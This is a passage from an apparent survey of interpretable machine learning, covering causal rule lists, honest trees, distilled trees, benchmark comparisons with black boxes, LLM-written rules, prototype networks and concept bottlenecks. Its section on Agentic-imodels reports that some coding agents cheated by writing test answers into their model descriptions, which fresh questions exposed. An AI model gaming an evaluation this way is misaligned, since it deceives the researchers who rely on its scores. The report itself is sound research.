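Wang and Rudin attribute the inflation to the prior, the model's starting assumptions. In the wage study, the last increment could be anything from −$25 to $25, with an average of zero, and each of the six others could be anything from $0 to $25, with an average of $12.50. The prior average for the effect in the top group was therefore 6 × $12.50 = $75 an hour. The data outweighed most, but not all, of this.

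The constraint can also exaggerate the gaps between neighbouring groups. If the data alone give an estimated gap of zero with a standard error of $1, ruling out negative values raises the estimate to about $0.80, the mean of the positive half of the distribution. These gaps can add up over a long list. Wang and Rudin suggest a prior that lets a gap be exactly zero, so that neighbouring groups can share an effect.

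If the matching estimates are right, the fifth group, which contains 52% of the sample, has the second-largest effect. Before reaching it, someone working down the list would go through 1,672 people in groups 2 to 4 for whom the effect is smaller, including 649 for whom it is only $0.40. The model can't assign a high effect to the fifth group without assigning an even higher one to each group above it. Moving the fifth rule up the list would also change which people it covers.

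The constraint isn't the only cause of the disagreement, though. The unconstrained estimates also fall from line to line, and they put the fifth group at $1.12, even further from the matching estimate. Regression and matching give different answers for this group, and the study doesn't show which is right. Someone who saw only the falling column would not know about the disagreement, so an analyst should always print other estimates beside that column, as Wang and Rudin did.

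### Whether the wage effects are causal

A treatment is normally something that people can give or withhold, but nobody can assign a person's gender. The meaning of "the wage this woman would have had as a man" is also unclear. It could be her wage if she had been a man from birth, or her wage if an employer had believed she was a man when she applied for the job. These are different comparisons, and nothing in the model specifies which one is meant.

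The features are also a problem. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) requires features to be "known not to be affected by the treatment", but gender, the treatment here, may well affect someone's occupation, industry and education. Suppose engineers earn $20 an hour and clerks $10, whatever their gender, and 60% of men and 20% of women are engineers, while the rest are clerks. Men then earn $16 on average and women $12. A list that compares men and women within each occupation would report an effect of zero, even if the $4 gap exists entirely because employers refuse to hire more women as engineers.

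Being a householder is an even less suitable feature, because it may depend on a person's wage, which is the outcome. Wang and Rudin also removed unemployed people from the data, so the list leaves out any effect of gender on finding a job. The list is therefore better read as a description of pay gaps among similar workers than as a ranking of causal effects. That could still help someone decide which employers to investigate first.

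These objections concern the application more than the method, and they wouldn't apply to a randomised drug trial with features recorded before treatment. Two other objections would still apply. Wang and Rudin used the same people to choose the groups and to estimate their effects, and they didn't compare their lists with causal trees, the main alternative. They argue that greedy construction weakens causal trees and that people find it hard to rank the trees' groups, but they report no experiment that tests either claim.

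### Estimating effects on fresh data

Using the same data to separate groups and to estimate their effects tends to exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose two groups have the same true effect, and the estimated difference between them has a standard error of $1. An algorithm that separates the groups only if the first group's estimate is more than $1 higher will do so about one time in six. When it does, the reported difference will average about $1.50, although the true difference is zero. Such errors are more likely when the algorithm searches through thousands of lists.

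Athey and Imbens solve this by building an "honest" tree. They split the data at random, use one part to choose the groups, and use the other to estimate the effect in each group. The second part had no influence on the choice, so its estimates aren't biased towards large differences. When choosing the groups, their algorithm favours splits that separate people with different effects and penalises small groups because the estimates for them will be noisy.

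They tested this in simulations with 2, 10 and 20 features. For ordinary causal trees, which use the same data for both steps, intervals that should have contained the true effect 90% of the time did so only 80% to 85% of the time. For honest trees, they did so 89% to 90% of the time. But honest trees have less data for each step. With 1,000 cases in total, ordinary trees had 7% to 24% lower squared error. Honest trees could also be larger, with 12 groups on average compared with 6 for ordinary trees in the simulation with 20 features and 1,000 cases for each step.

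Researchers disagree about whether honesty is worth this drawback. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) introduced the causal forest, a black box that combines many causal trees, and reported that honesty can reduce error as well as bias. But *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) says there is no general agreement about when to use honest trees. It leaves honesty out of its main simulations because honest trees need large samples, and it cites a study of simulated trials in which forests did better without honesty.

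Honesty also doesn't ensure that the tree finds the right groups. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that even with unlimited data, the estimates of shallow honest trees can fail to approach the true effect for some kinds of people.

An analyst could split the data in the same way for a causal falling rule list, using one half to choose the rules and the other to estimate the effects. Requiring the new estimates to fall from one line to the next could still distort them. Without that requirement, some might rise, but the reader would then at least know that the order is uncertain.

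### Rule sets and rule ensembles

Someone who only needs to know whom to treat may not need a full ranking. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Causal Rule Sets for Identifying Subgroups with Enhanced Treatment Effect*, look for a single group with an unusually large effect. (This is Tong Wang. Fulton Wang worked with Rudin on the falling lists.) A person belongs to the group if at least one of a few short rules applies, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. The model is

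log-odds of a good outcome = v · x + γ₀T + γ₁A + γ₂TA,

where T is 1 for treated people and A is 1 for members of the group. The weight γ₂ measures how much more the treatment helps members than other people.

The method relies on black boxes to choose its candidate rules. Two random forests predict each person's outcome with and without treatment, and the algorithm mines rules from the people they predict will do better with treatment. A search then picks a small set of rules that work well together.

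One application used 12,684 survey responses on whether drivers would accept a coupon. The treatment was that the venue lay in the direction they were already driving. The learned group was drivers in snowy weather who either were not travelling with friends, or were 45 or younger and had an immediate destination. This group made up 8.9% of cases, and the treatment raised its acceptance rate by 40 percentage points. Tong Wang and Rudin used 60% of the data for learning, 20% for choosing among models and 20% for the final estimates, which avoids the double use of data in the wage study. Their rule sets were competitive with three tree-based methods on group size and treatment effect, and offered a wider choice of sizes.

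*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) makes the choice between group size and effect size explicit. Its method starts from any existing estimate of the treatment effects and produces a series of rule sets, from small groups with large effects to large groups with smaller ones. A hospital could pick the set that matches the number of patients it can treat.

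Lee, Bargagli-Stoffi and Dominici (2020), in *Causal Rule Ensemble*, give up separate groups altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Set aside about 75% of the data for estimating effects.
2. On the rest, estimate each person's effect with a black box, and fit many small trees to the estimates.
3. Collect the rules from all the trees and keep the few that best explain the estimates.
4. On the data set aside, estimate how much each rule adds to or subtracts from the effect.

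In simulations, the method found 4 to 7 rules, compared with 10 to 84 for honest causal trees, and it identified more of the true rules. Lee and colleagues also compared its error with that of a black box, a Bayesian causal forest trained on all the data:

| Cases | Error of the rules | Error of the black box |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.478 | 0.391 |
| 1,000 | 0.343 | 0.355 |
| 1,500 | 0.276 | 0.309 |
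| 2,000 | 0.231 | 0.237 |

The readable model was worse with 500 cases but slightly better with 1,000 or more. This comparison favours the readable model because the true effects in the simulation followed two simple rules.

Lee and colleagues then studied whether air pollution raised the five-year death rate among older Americans, using 110,911 matched pairs. The baseline group is white people over 85 and those aged 81 to 85 who qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In this group, high levels of fine particles raised the death rate by 7.0 percentage points. A white man of 70 who doesn't qualify for Medicaid meets three of the four rules, which subtract 1.2, 2.7 and 3.3 points, so his estimated effect is −0.2 points, or about zero. The rules are short, but unlike with a falling list, readers have to do some arithmetic to find a person's effect.

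This study wasn't randomised, so the researchers tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain their results. When the model also included neighbourhood features, a hidden factor that changed the odds of exposure by only 4% could have explained all the differences between groups. The harm to the baseline group remained even with a 5% change. The evidence that pollution kills people was therefore more robust than the evidence about who is most vulnerable. Wang and Rudin didn't run such a test on the wage list.

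### Small trees from flexible estimates

Since 2024, several researchers have used a method called distillation to learn small trees from black boxes. They estimate each person's treatment effect with a flexible model, called the teacher, and then fit one tree to those estimates. *Distilling interpretable causal trees from causal forests* (Rehill, 2024) used a causal forest as the teacher. In most simulations with noisy data or many correlated features, the single tree was more accurate than the forest.

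Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025) explain in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* why a teacher model helps. A causal tree works directly with individual outcomes, which vary for many reasons besides the treatment. The teacher smooths out much of this noise, so the tree's cut points depend less on which people happen to be in the sample. In an idealised calculation, halving the noise variance reduces the variance of a cut point by about 90%.

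Their method lets analysts use any teacher, and it estimates the final effects from outcomes in held-out data. The teacher therefore influences who belongs to which group but not the effect estimated for each group. Huang and colleagues prove that the tree finds the best groups as the sample grows, if certain conditions hold. One is that the teacher's estimates approach the true effects. Another is that at every step, splitting on a relevant feature is clearly better than splitting on an irrelevant one. Without the second condition, a greedily built tree can pick the wrong groups even with unlimited data.

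The first condition mattered in Huang and colleagues' simulations, which used 500 cases and 10 features. Trees with flexible, tree-based teachers recovered the true groups more accurately than causal trees, which often split on irrelevant features. A teacher limited to smooth curves did poorly because the true effects jumped at certain thresholds. To help analysts avoid bad teachers, Huang and colleagues measure how often pairs of people stay in the same group when the method runs on resampled data. The smooth teacher had the lowest stability of the four they tried. But this measure wouldn't detect a teacher that is consistently wrong.

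They applied the method to a trial of 1,056 HIV patients that compared a combination of two drugs with one drug alone. On average, the combination raised the share of patients who avoided serious decline by 13 percentage points. The tree used three features: CD8 immune cell count, body weight, and earlier treatment with similar drugs. Patients with low CD8 counts and low weight appeared not to benefit, while the effect was 22 to 23 points for those with high counts and less earlier treatment. These features make medical sense, since HIV can become resistant to drugs a patient has taken for a long time. The exact numbers are less certain, because only half the patients were available to estimate them. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error would be about 9 points, as large as the difference between a 22-point effect and the 13-point average.

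A causal falling rule list gives everyone in a group the same effect, whereas *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) lets the effect vary within each group according to a short formula. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) turns estimated effects into treatment rules that people can audit, for programmes that can't afford to treat everyone. It also notes that researchers can measure errors in estimated individual effects only when they know both potential outcomes, as in simulated data. Much of the evidence that one of these methods beats another therefore comes from simulations, whose designers decide how simple the true groups are.

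None of these trees lists its groups in order of effect, but an analyst can sort them afterwards. Unlike a rule in a list, each endpoint of a tree has a complete description of its own, so sorting doesn't change whom it covers. For a tree with five or six groups, sorting provides most of what a causal falling rule list offers, without forcing the estimates to fall. The falling list still has an advantage when there are many groups and staff need only the first few.

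## Measuring what the simple model costs in accuracy

Once a hospital has a rule list, it needs to know how many correct predictions it gives up by not using a black box. Published estimates range from none to many, partly because researchers have used different data and compared the models in different ways.

### A fair comparison

Both models should learn from the same cases and start from the same features. If the rule list needs numbers cut into bins, the black box should still get the original numbers, since a hospital that deployed it would use those. Running the black box on the binned features as well shows how much of the gap between the two models comes from the bins. In Babbar and colleagues' intensive-care study, the bins accounted for 5 points of the 7-point gap.

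Both models should also be strong examples of their kind. Breiman's comparison of random forests with CART trees, for example, did not show how well better trees would do. The opposite mistake is to compare a carefully built rule list with a black box on its default settings. Each method should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

Choosing a model's settings on the same cases used for its final score inflates that score. Suppose an analyst tries 200 settings of one method on 400 cases, and all 200 models are truly 65% accurate. If their scores varied independently, the best would score about 71.5% by luck. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but it still favours whichever method the analyst tuned more.

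Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by using two loops. The outer loop sets aside part of the data for the final score. The inner loop splits the remaining data again, and the analyst chooses settings using only those splits. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that learn from tables, used eight inner splits and tested up to 201 settings per method. Replacing the inner cross-validation with a single validation set lowered the scores and shifted the rankings towards methods that already average several models.

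### What a test set can detect

Models that predict rearrest are wrong about 35% of the time. With 400 test cases, the standard error of such a model's measured error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

A 95% interval therefore extends almost 5 points either side of the measured error. Comparing two models on the same cases is more precise, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If two similarly accurate models disagree on a share d of n cases, the standard error of the gap between their error rates is about √(d/n). The next table assumes they disagree on 10% of cases.

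| Test cases | 95% margin for one model's error | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±4.7 points | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 points | ±1.0 point |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±0.6 points |

With 400 test cases, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real accuracy loss of 3 percentage points, so a report of "no significant difference" may mean only that the test set was too small. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

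These margins account for chance variation in the choice of test cases but not training cases. An analyst can measure the variation due to training cases by repeating the whole procedure on different splits. Erickson and colleagues used 30 outer splits for data sets with fewer than 2,500 cases and 9 for larger ones.

### Calibration and subgroups

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed rates, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome. Accuracy and AUROC can both miss poor calibration. Suppose a hospital phones every patient with a predicted risk above 25%. A model that predicts 30% for patients whose true risk is 20% will cause unnecessary calls, even if it ranks all patients correctly. A comparison should therefore show predicted and observed rates for both models.

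A small average loss in accuracy can also include a large loss for a few people. If a rule list is as accurate as the black box for 90% of patients but 10 points worse for the rest, the overall gap is only 1 point. Rule lists are prone to this because each rule must cover a minimum share of the training data, which prevents them from describing small groups. Checking for it takes a lot of data. In a test set of 400 patients, a 10% subgroup has 40 members, and if the measured error rate for that subgroup is 35%, its standard error is 7.5 points.

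### One-rule classifiers, COMPAS and the FICO challenge

Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993) was an early sign that a simple model could lose little accuracy. Holte's program made each prediction from a single feature. On most of the 16 data sets, its rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than the decision trees of the time. But those trees were a weak baseline by today's standards, and the data sets were small and researchers used them because they were available.

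The best-known comparison since then concerns COMPAS. Rudin reports that the three-rule CORELS list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives in Broward County. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the same county's records, compared with about 67% for a logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions.

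This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't show what a modern learning algorithm could do, because COMPAS is a hand-designed tool. But Dressel and Farid also trained a more flexible classifier, a support vector machine, on seven features, and it did no better than the two-feature model. According to Rudin, standard and interpretable methods also perform about equally well for other types of crime and other definitions of reoffending. Records of age and past offences may not contain enough information for any model to do much better.

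Mistakes in data entry may also have lowered COMPAS's accuracy. If staff enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms will have at least one mistake, compared with 3% if they enter only the three facts that the CORELS list needs. When researchers test a new black box on clean records, they don't measure this loss of accuracy.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked teams to build a black box from data on applicants for home equity loans and explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, and reported that the best black boxes were less than 1 percentage point more accurate. Erickson and colleagues later tested many methods on the same data with a stricter procedure. Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.798, an interpretable additive model 0.799 and logistic regression 0.786. Scores varied by about 0.005 between training samples, so the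 first two were tied.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

For example, a patient might start at −2.0 and get +0.6 for being 71, +0.9 for two earlier admissions and +0.3 for living alone. The total of −0.2 corresponds to a probability of 45%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves from many small trees and can add terms for selected pairs of features.

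Anyone can check an EBM's curves one at a time and notice, for example, that risk oddly falls after age 80. But a model with 40 features has at least 40 curves, so in Lipton's terms it is decomposable but not simulatable. An EBM would not suit a court that wanted a defendant to be able to work through the calculation.

### Additive models against black boxes

Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 benchmark data sets and kept 51, of which 30 have a yes-or-no outcome. They rejected duplicates and data sets with quality problems or outcomes that followed a fixed formula. The EBM's creators supplied the range of settings to try for it.

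The next table shows AUROC on seven of the 30 data sets, including the most extreme cases. CatBoost is a widely used form of boosted trees. TabPFNv2 is a neural network pretrained on many other tabular data sets. It reads the training cases along with each new case. Erickson and colleagues ran it only on data sets with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features.

| Data | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabPFNv2 |
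|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.736 | 0.746 |
| FICO home equity loans | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.924 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | – |
| Software defects | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.773 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| Amazon employees' access rights | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | – |

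Across all 30 data sets, the published scores average 0.4 AUROC points higher for CatBoost than for the EBM, where a point is 0.01. CatBoost's median lead is only 0.1 points. CatBoost scored higher on 17 data sets and the EBM on 12, and they tied on one. The gap was less than 1 point on 26 data sets, but CatBoost led by 3.7 points on the coupon data and 4.1 on the Amazon data.

Logistic regression did much worse, trailing CatBoost by 2.8 points on average. On the customer churn data, it trailed by 10.6 points, while the EBM slightly outperformed CatBoost. An analyst who tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that this task needs a black box.

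Small differences in AUROC can matter when scores are close to 1. On the airline data, CatBoost leads the EBM by only 0.9 points, but the EBM puts 1.4% of pairs in the wrong order, almost three times CatBoost's 0.5%.

The benchmark's leaderboard makes the EBM look worse. It uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another but not by how much. The EBM's rating is 1292 and CatBoost's is 1489, which implies that CatBoost should win about 76% of their comparisons. The rating also covers 13 tasks where the model predicts a number, and the EBM often lost by more on these. For house prices in Miami, its typical error was 25% larger than CatBoost's.

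These results slightly overstate the EBM's readability, because every EBM score comes from an ensemble of eight copies, each trained on different parts of the data. The best scores also come from mixing several settings. A hospital that wanted one set of curves would have to combine the copies or train a single model. Without mixing or tuning the settings, the EBM's average falls by only 0.2 points.

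TabPFNv2 is harder for the EBM to match. On the 20 yes-or-no data sets it could handle, TabPFNv2 scored 0.8 points higher on average, and the EBM did better on only two. Two of the researchers behind the benchmark also helped create TabPFNv2. The scores date from June 2025, and developers have since released stronger pretrained models such as TabPFN-2.5, so the gap may have grown. A hospital that compares models should rerun the comparison every few years.

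### What very short models cost

The TabArena benchmark includes no rule lists or small trees, so its small gaps don't apply to them. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested models that a person can use without a computer. Their method has three steps:

1. Select up to k features, adding the most useful one each time.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those features.
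3. Rescale the weights and round them to whole numbers, for instance from −3 to 3.

The result is a checklist of points to add up. On 21 public data sets, checklists with at most five features had an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 92% for random forests that used all the features (20 on average).

Logistic regression on all the features did about as well as the five-feature checklists, and rounding accounted for less than 1 point of the loss. So the forests' advantage came mainly from patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as a feature that matters only in combination with another. A short rule list can express some of these patterns, because one condition can join two features.

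Researchers disagree about the rounding step. Rudin writes that rounding a logistic regression doesn't tend to give accurate models, and recommends searching directly for the best whole-number weights. Jung and colleagues compared their checklists with SLIM, a method from Rudin's group that searches this way. Both were 86% accurate on average, though SLIM completed its search within six hours on only 7 of the 21 data sets.

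Jung and colleagues also compared their checklists with unaided human judgement, which many courts would otherwise use. From more than 100,000 cases, they estimated that judges following a simple rule for pretrial release could detain a third fewer people and still have more defendants appear in court. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared, so this estimate depends on assumptions that the researchers tested but could not confirm.

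Evidence on rule lists and small trees is thinner. The falling rule lists described earlier trailed random forests by up to 0.06 in AUROC. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares interpretable methods with each other on 79 yes-or-no data sets, but includes no black boxes. EBMs led slightly, while logistic regression, ordinary trees of depth six or less and provably optimal sparse trees had similar spreads of scores. That similarity is only weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because some data sets are so much harder than others that the spreads would overlap even if one method won by 2 points every time. The study also found that features of a data set, such as its size or class balance, didn't reliably predict which method would do best, so an analyst has to try several.

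### Why studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different models as interpretable. In TabArena, the average loss was 0.4 points for EBMs and 2.8 for logistic regression; on Jung and colleagues' data, it was 5 points for five-feature checklists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off, but that comparison focused on additive models, so someone who needs a list of five rules can't rely on it.

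The gap also depends on the features. The Amazon data consist largely of codes for managers, roles and resources, which CatBoost has special methods for handling. CatBoost beat XGBoost, another form of boosted trees, by 2.1 points on these data, about half its lead over the EBM. Much of the EBM's loss therefore probably reflects how the methods treat codes. On the coupon data, CatBoost beat XGBoost by only 0.1 points, so the EBM's loss there more likely comes from combinations of features that it doesn't represent. For example, a driver might want a coupon for a bar only when travelling with friends in the evening.

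Sample size also seems to matter. Excluding the coupon and Amazon data, CatBoost's average lead over the EBM was zero on the 19 data sets small enough for TabPFNv2 and 0.5 points on the other nine. This fits Dziugaite and colleagues' argument that a constraint reduces accuracy more as data accumulate, although nine data sets are too few to settle the question. TabPFNv2 complicates the argument because it did well on small data sets, where a flexible model would be expected to do poorly. It had already learned from other data sets which patterns are likely. Limited data is therefore a weaker reason to favour a simple model than it was before pretrained models existed.

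Some evidence supports the idea that noise narrows the gap. CatBoost led the EBM by an average of 0.1 points on the 11 data sets where CatBoost's AUROC was below 0.8, and by 0.6 on the other 19, but nearly all of that difference comes from the coupon and Amazon data. Comparing studies gives clearer evidence. Jung and colleagues' data sets include chess endgames, poisonous mushrooms and cars rated by fixed criteria, whose outcomes involve little or no chance. Erickson and colleagues left out such tasks and found smaller gaps.

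### AI agents that write rules

Interpretable models also take expert time. Rudin notes that someone who knows the subject has to construct the features and decide what would make a model readable, and that many organisations have no such analysts. She argues that in high-stakes decisions this effort costs less than a flawed model. In 2026, researchers began to hand some of this work to AI agents.

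Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, used a large language model (LLM) to write rules. Their method, CLIPPER, builds a model in rounds:

1. Draw up to 100 training cases, favouring those that the current rules get wrong.
2. Ask the LLM for one rule that picks out positive cases, written as a short program.
3. Score the rule on all the training cases and keep it if it helps enough.
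4. Give the rule a weight of about ½ log(p/q), where p and q are the shares of positive and negative cases it covers, counting difficult cases more heavily.

To classify someone, the finished model starts with a default score and adds the weight of every rule that applies. It predicts "yes" if the total is positive, without using the LLM. The model is a weighted set of rules rather than a rule list, so several rules can affect one prediction. The median model size ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of data.

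Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, an older method that builds the same kind of model but finds each rule by greedy search. In the version of CLIPPER tested here, the LLM could look up how many positive and negative cases a proposed rule covered. The next table gives average test error on seven data sets, including COMPAS and the FICO loans.

| Training cases | LLM writes the rules | Search finds the rules |
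|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |

The LLM did better than the search with few cases but worse with many. Another version gave the LLM the best single condition the search had found for each feature. This version had lower average error than CORELS and several other rule learners at all five sample sizes in that comparison. Only the full SLIPPER search beat it, at 2,000 cases.

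The LLM's advantage seems to come partly from what it learned about the subject in training. When the researchers replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless labels, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. An LLM may have learned that people with more education tend to earn more, so it needs fewer cases to find that rule. Its training data may also have included these well-known data sets, in which case it would do less well on a hospital's private records. A rule about defendants could reflect a prejudice in the training text, although a reader can at least see the rule and reject it.

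With an inexpensive LLM, each model cost about 4 cents to learn. General-purpose coding agents that were given the whole task did about as well when they ran on the strongest LLMs, but most of those agents cost between 39 cents and about a dollar per model. The agents often wrote search programs instead of writing rules themselves, and some tried to download existing rule learners. Kumar and colleagues mainly compare against other interpretable methods, so their results don't show how much worse the rules perform than the best black boxes. They also warn that readable rules and good benchmark scores don't make a model suitable for decisions about individuals.

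In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to invent new kinds of interpretable model. The agents repeatedly rewrote a program and tested its predictions on 65 data sets. Each time, they also tested whether an LLM could use the fitted model's printed description to answer questions about it, such as what it predicts for a certain input or which feature matters most. All the tasks involved predicting a number, and none used more than 1,000 cases.

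The researchers ranked 483 models on each data set and scaled the average ranks from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN-2.5 scored 0.16 and HingeEBM, one of the agents' models, scored 0.19, though ranks don't show how much accuracy separates two models. The LLM answered 71% of the questions about HingeEBM correctly, but only 17% of those about TabPFN-2.5. Earlier interpretable models had not combined such good predictions with such clear descriptions.

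Some of the agents cheated by writing the answers to the test questions into the descriptions. The researchers detected this with 157 new questions, on which those models did much worse. HingeEBM's 71% comes from the new questions, but its description shows a simplified equation while a more precise model makes the predictions. The equation is therefore an approximation, and readers would need to know its fidelity before relying on it. Singh and colleagues also didn't test the descriptions on people, so a model that an LLM can interpret may still confuse a doctor or a judge.

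## Images, text and language models

The comparisons so far used tables whose columns mean something, such as age or number of past offences. Photographs and written notes have no such columns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a rule such as "if the pixel in row 80, column 100 is dark, predict crow" fails if the bird moves slightly to the left. Whether a dark pixel belongs to a wing, an eye or a branch depends on the pixels around it. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their meaning also depends on context. A rule that looks for "chest pain" in a medical note treats "severe chest pain" and "denies chest pain" alike.

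A short rule for classifying images or text needs features such as "has black wings" or "has chest pain", which must be calculated from the raw input. Engineers used to write functions for this by hand. Neural networks now learn the features from examples, usually with better results, but the way they calculate those features is opaque. The rule "if the bird has black wings, predict crow" is only as clear as the millions of weights that determine whether the wings count as black. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks make only the last steps of the calculation readable.

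### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Rudin was a member of the team. To identify a bird, the model works in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, a standard type of neural network for images, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells gets a list of between 128 and 512 numbers that describes that part of the picture.
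2. The model compares every cell with stored prototypes, which are similar lists taken from training photographs. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 0.7 when d² is 1, 4.6 when d² is 0.01, and 9.2 when the lists are identical. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head and 4.4 against a stored wing.

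Training first moves the parts of each photograph close to prototypes of the right species and away from those of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real training photograph, so every prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it pushes the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero, so someone checking a prediction mainly needs to look at the ten comparisons for the predicted species.

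Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks and compared each modified network with its original version. The next table gives their accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird.

| Base network | Original | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
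| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the weaker networks but lowered that of the stronger ones. The best network with prototypes was 2.1 points less accurate than the best without them. Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best rival trained on cropped photographs, but tripled the number of comparisons to check. On uncropped photographs, three combined networks reached 80.8%, while the best network in the comparison reached 86.5%.

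The explanation also relies on the assumption that parts the model scores as similar look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) shows that parts the model scores as similar can look different to people, and that parts that look similar to people can get different scores. Changes to a photograph that were too small for people to see made a trained ProtoPNet match its prototypes to arbitrary regions. The final sum is readable, but the distances used to compute it come from the convolutional network, which is still opaque.

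*HIVE* (2021) tested the assumption by asking people to rate the similarity of the matched parts. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). On a task where guessing would give 50%, participants scored 53.6% in one study and 52.8% in another, although they understood how a decision tree works. The evidence on ProtoPNet is less clear. A negative correlation would have indicated agreement, and the two measured values were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was statistically significant, but a larger study might have confirmed the second.

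A single picture also does not show whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, lists a later design that illustrates each concept with several pictures.

### Concept bottlenecks

Another approach is to name the features in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict concepts chosen by people, then use only those concepts to predict the label. To grade arthritis from a knee x-ray, the model predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and calculates the grade from them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and the model will recalculate the grade. Training requires images that people have already labeled with the concepts.

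If g turns an image x into concepts and f turns concepts into a label, the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concepts, and g learns separately to predict them.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the error in the label plus λ times the errors in the concepts.

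They tested these on 36,369 x-rays and on 11,788 photographs of birds, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Error in bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. It lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The joint model came closest to the standard network, but it used λ = 0.01, so an error in one concept counted a hundredth as much as an error in the species. This low weight made it easier for the concepts to change meaning during training.

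The final step isn't always readable either. For birds, it is a weighted sum of the concepts, but for x-rays Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer neural network. A radiologist can see the ten concepts and test what happens when one changes, but can't work through the calculation by hand. Using a rule list or small tree in place of the network would solve this problem, if it were accurate enough.

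### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept's score can contain more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model predicts "bone spur" for 100 knees, of which 50 have severe arthritis and 50 have mild arthritis. The answer "yes" doesn't separate the two groups. But if the model gives every severe case a probability of 0.9 and every mild case 0.7, the next step can use those scores to separate them perfectly. A radiologist would think the grade depended on bone spurs, when it depended on something else that the network encoded in the score.

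*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c is the yes/no concept, ĉ is its probability, and H is the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the uncertainty is 1 bit given only the "yes" and 0 given the probability as well, so the leakage is 1 bit.

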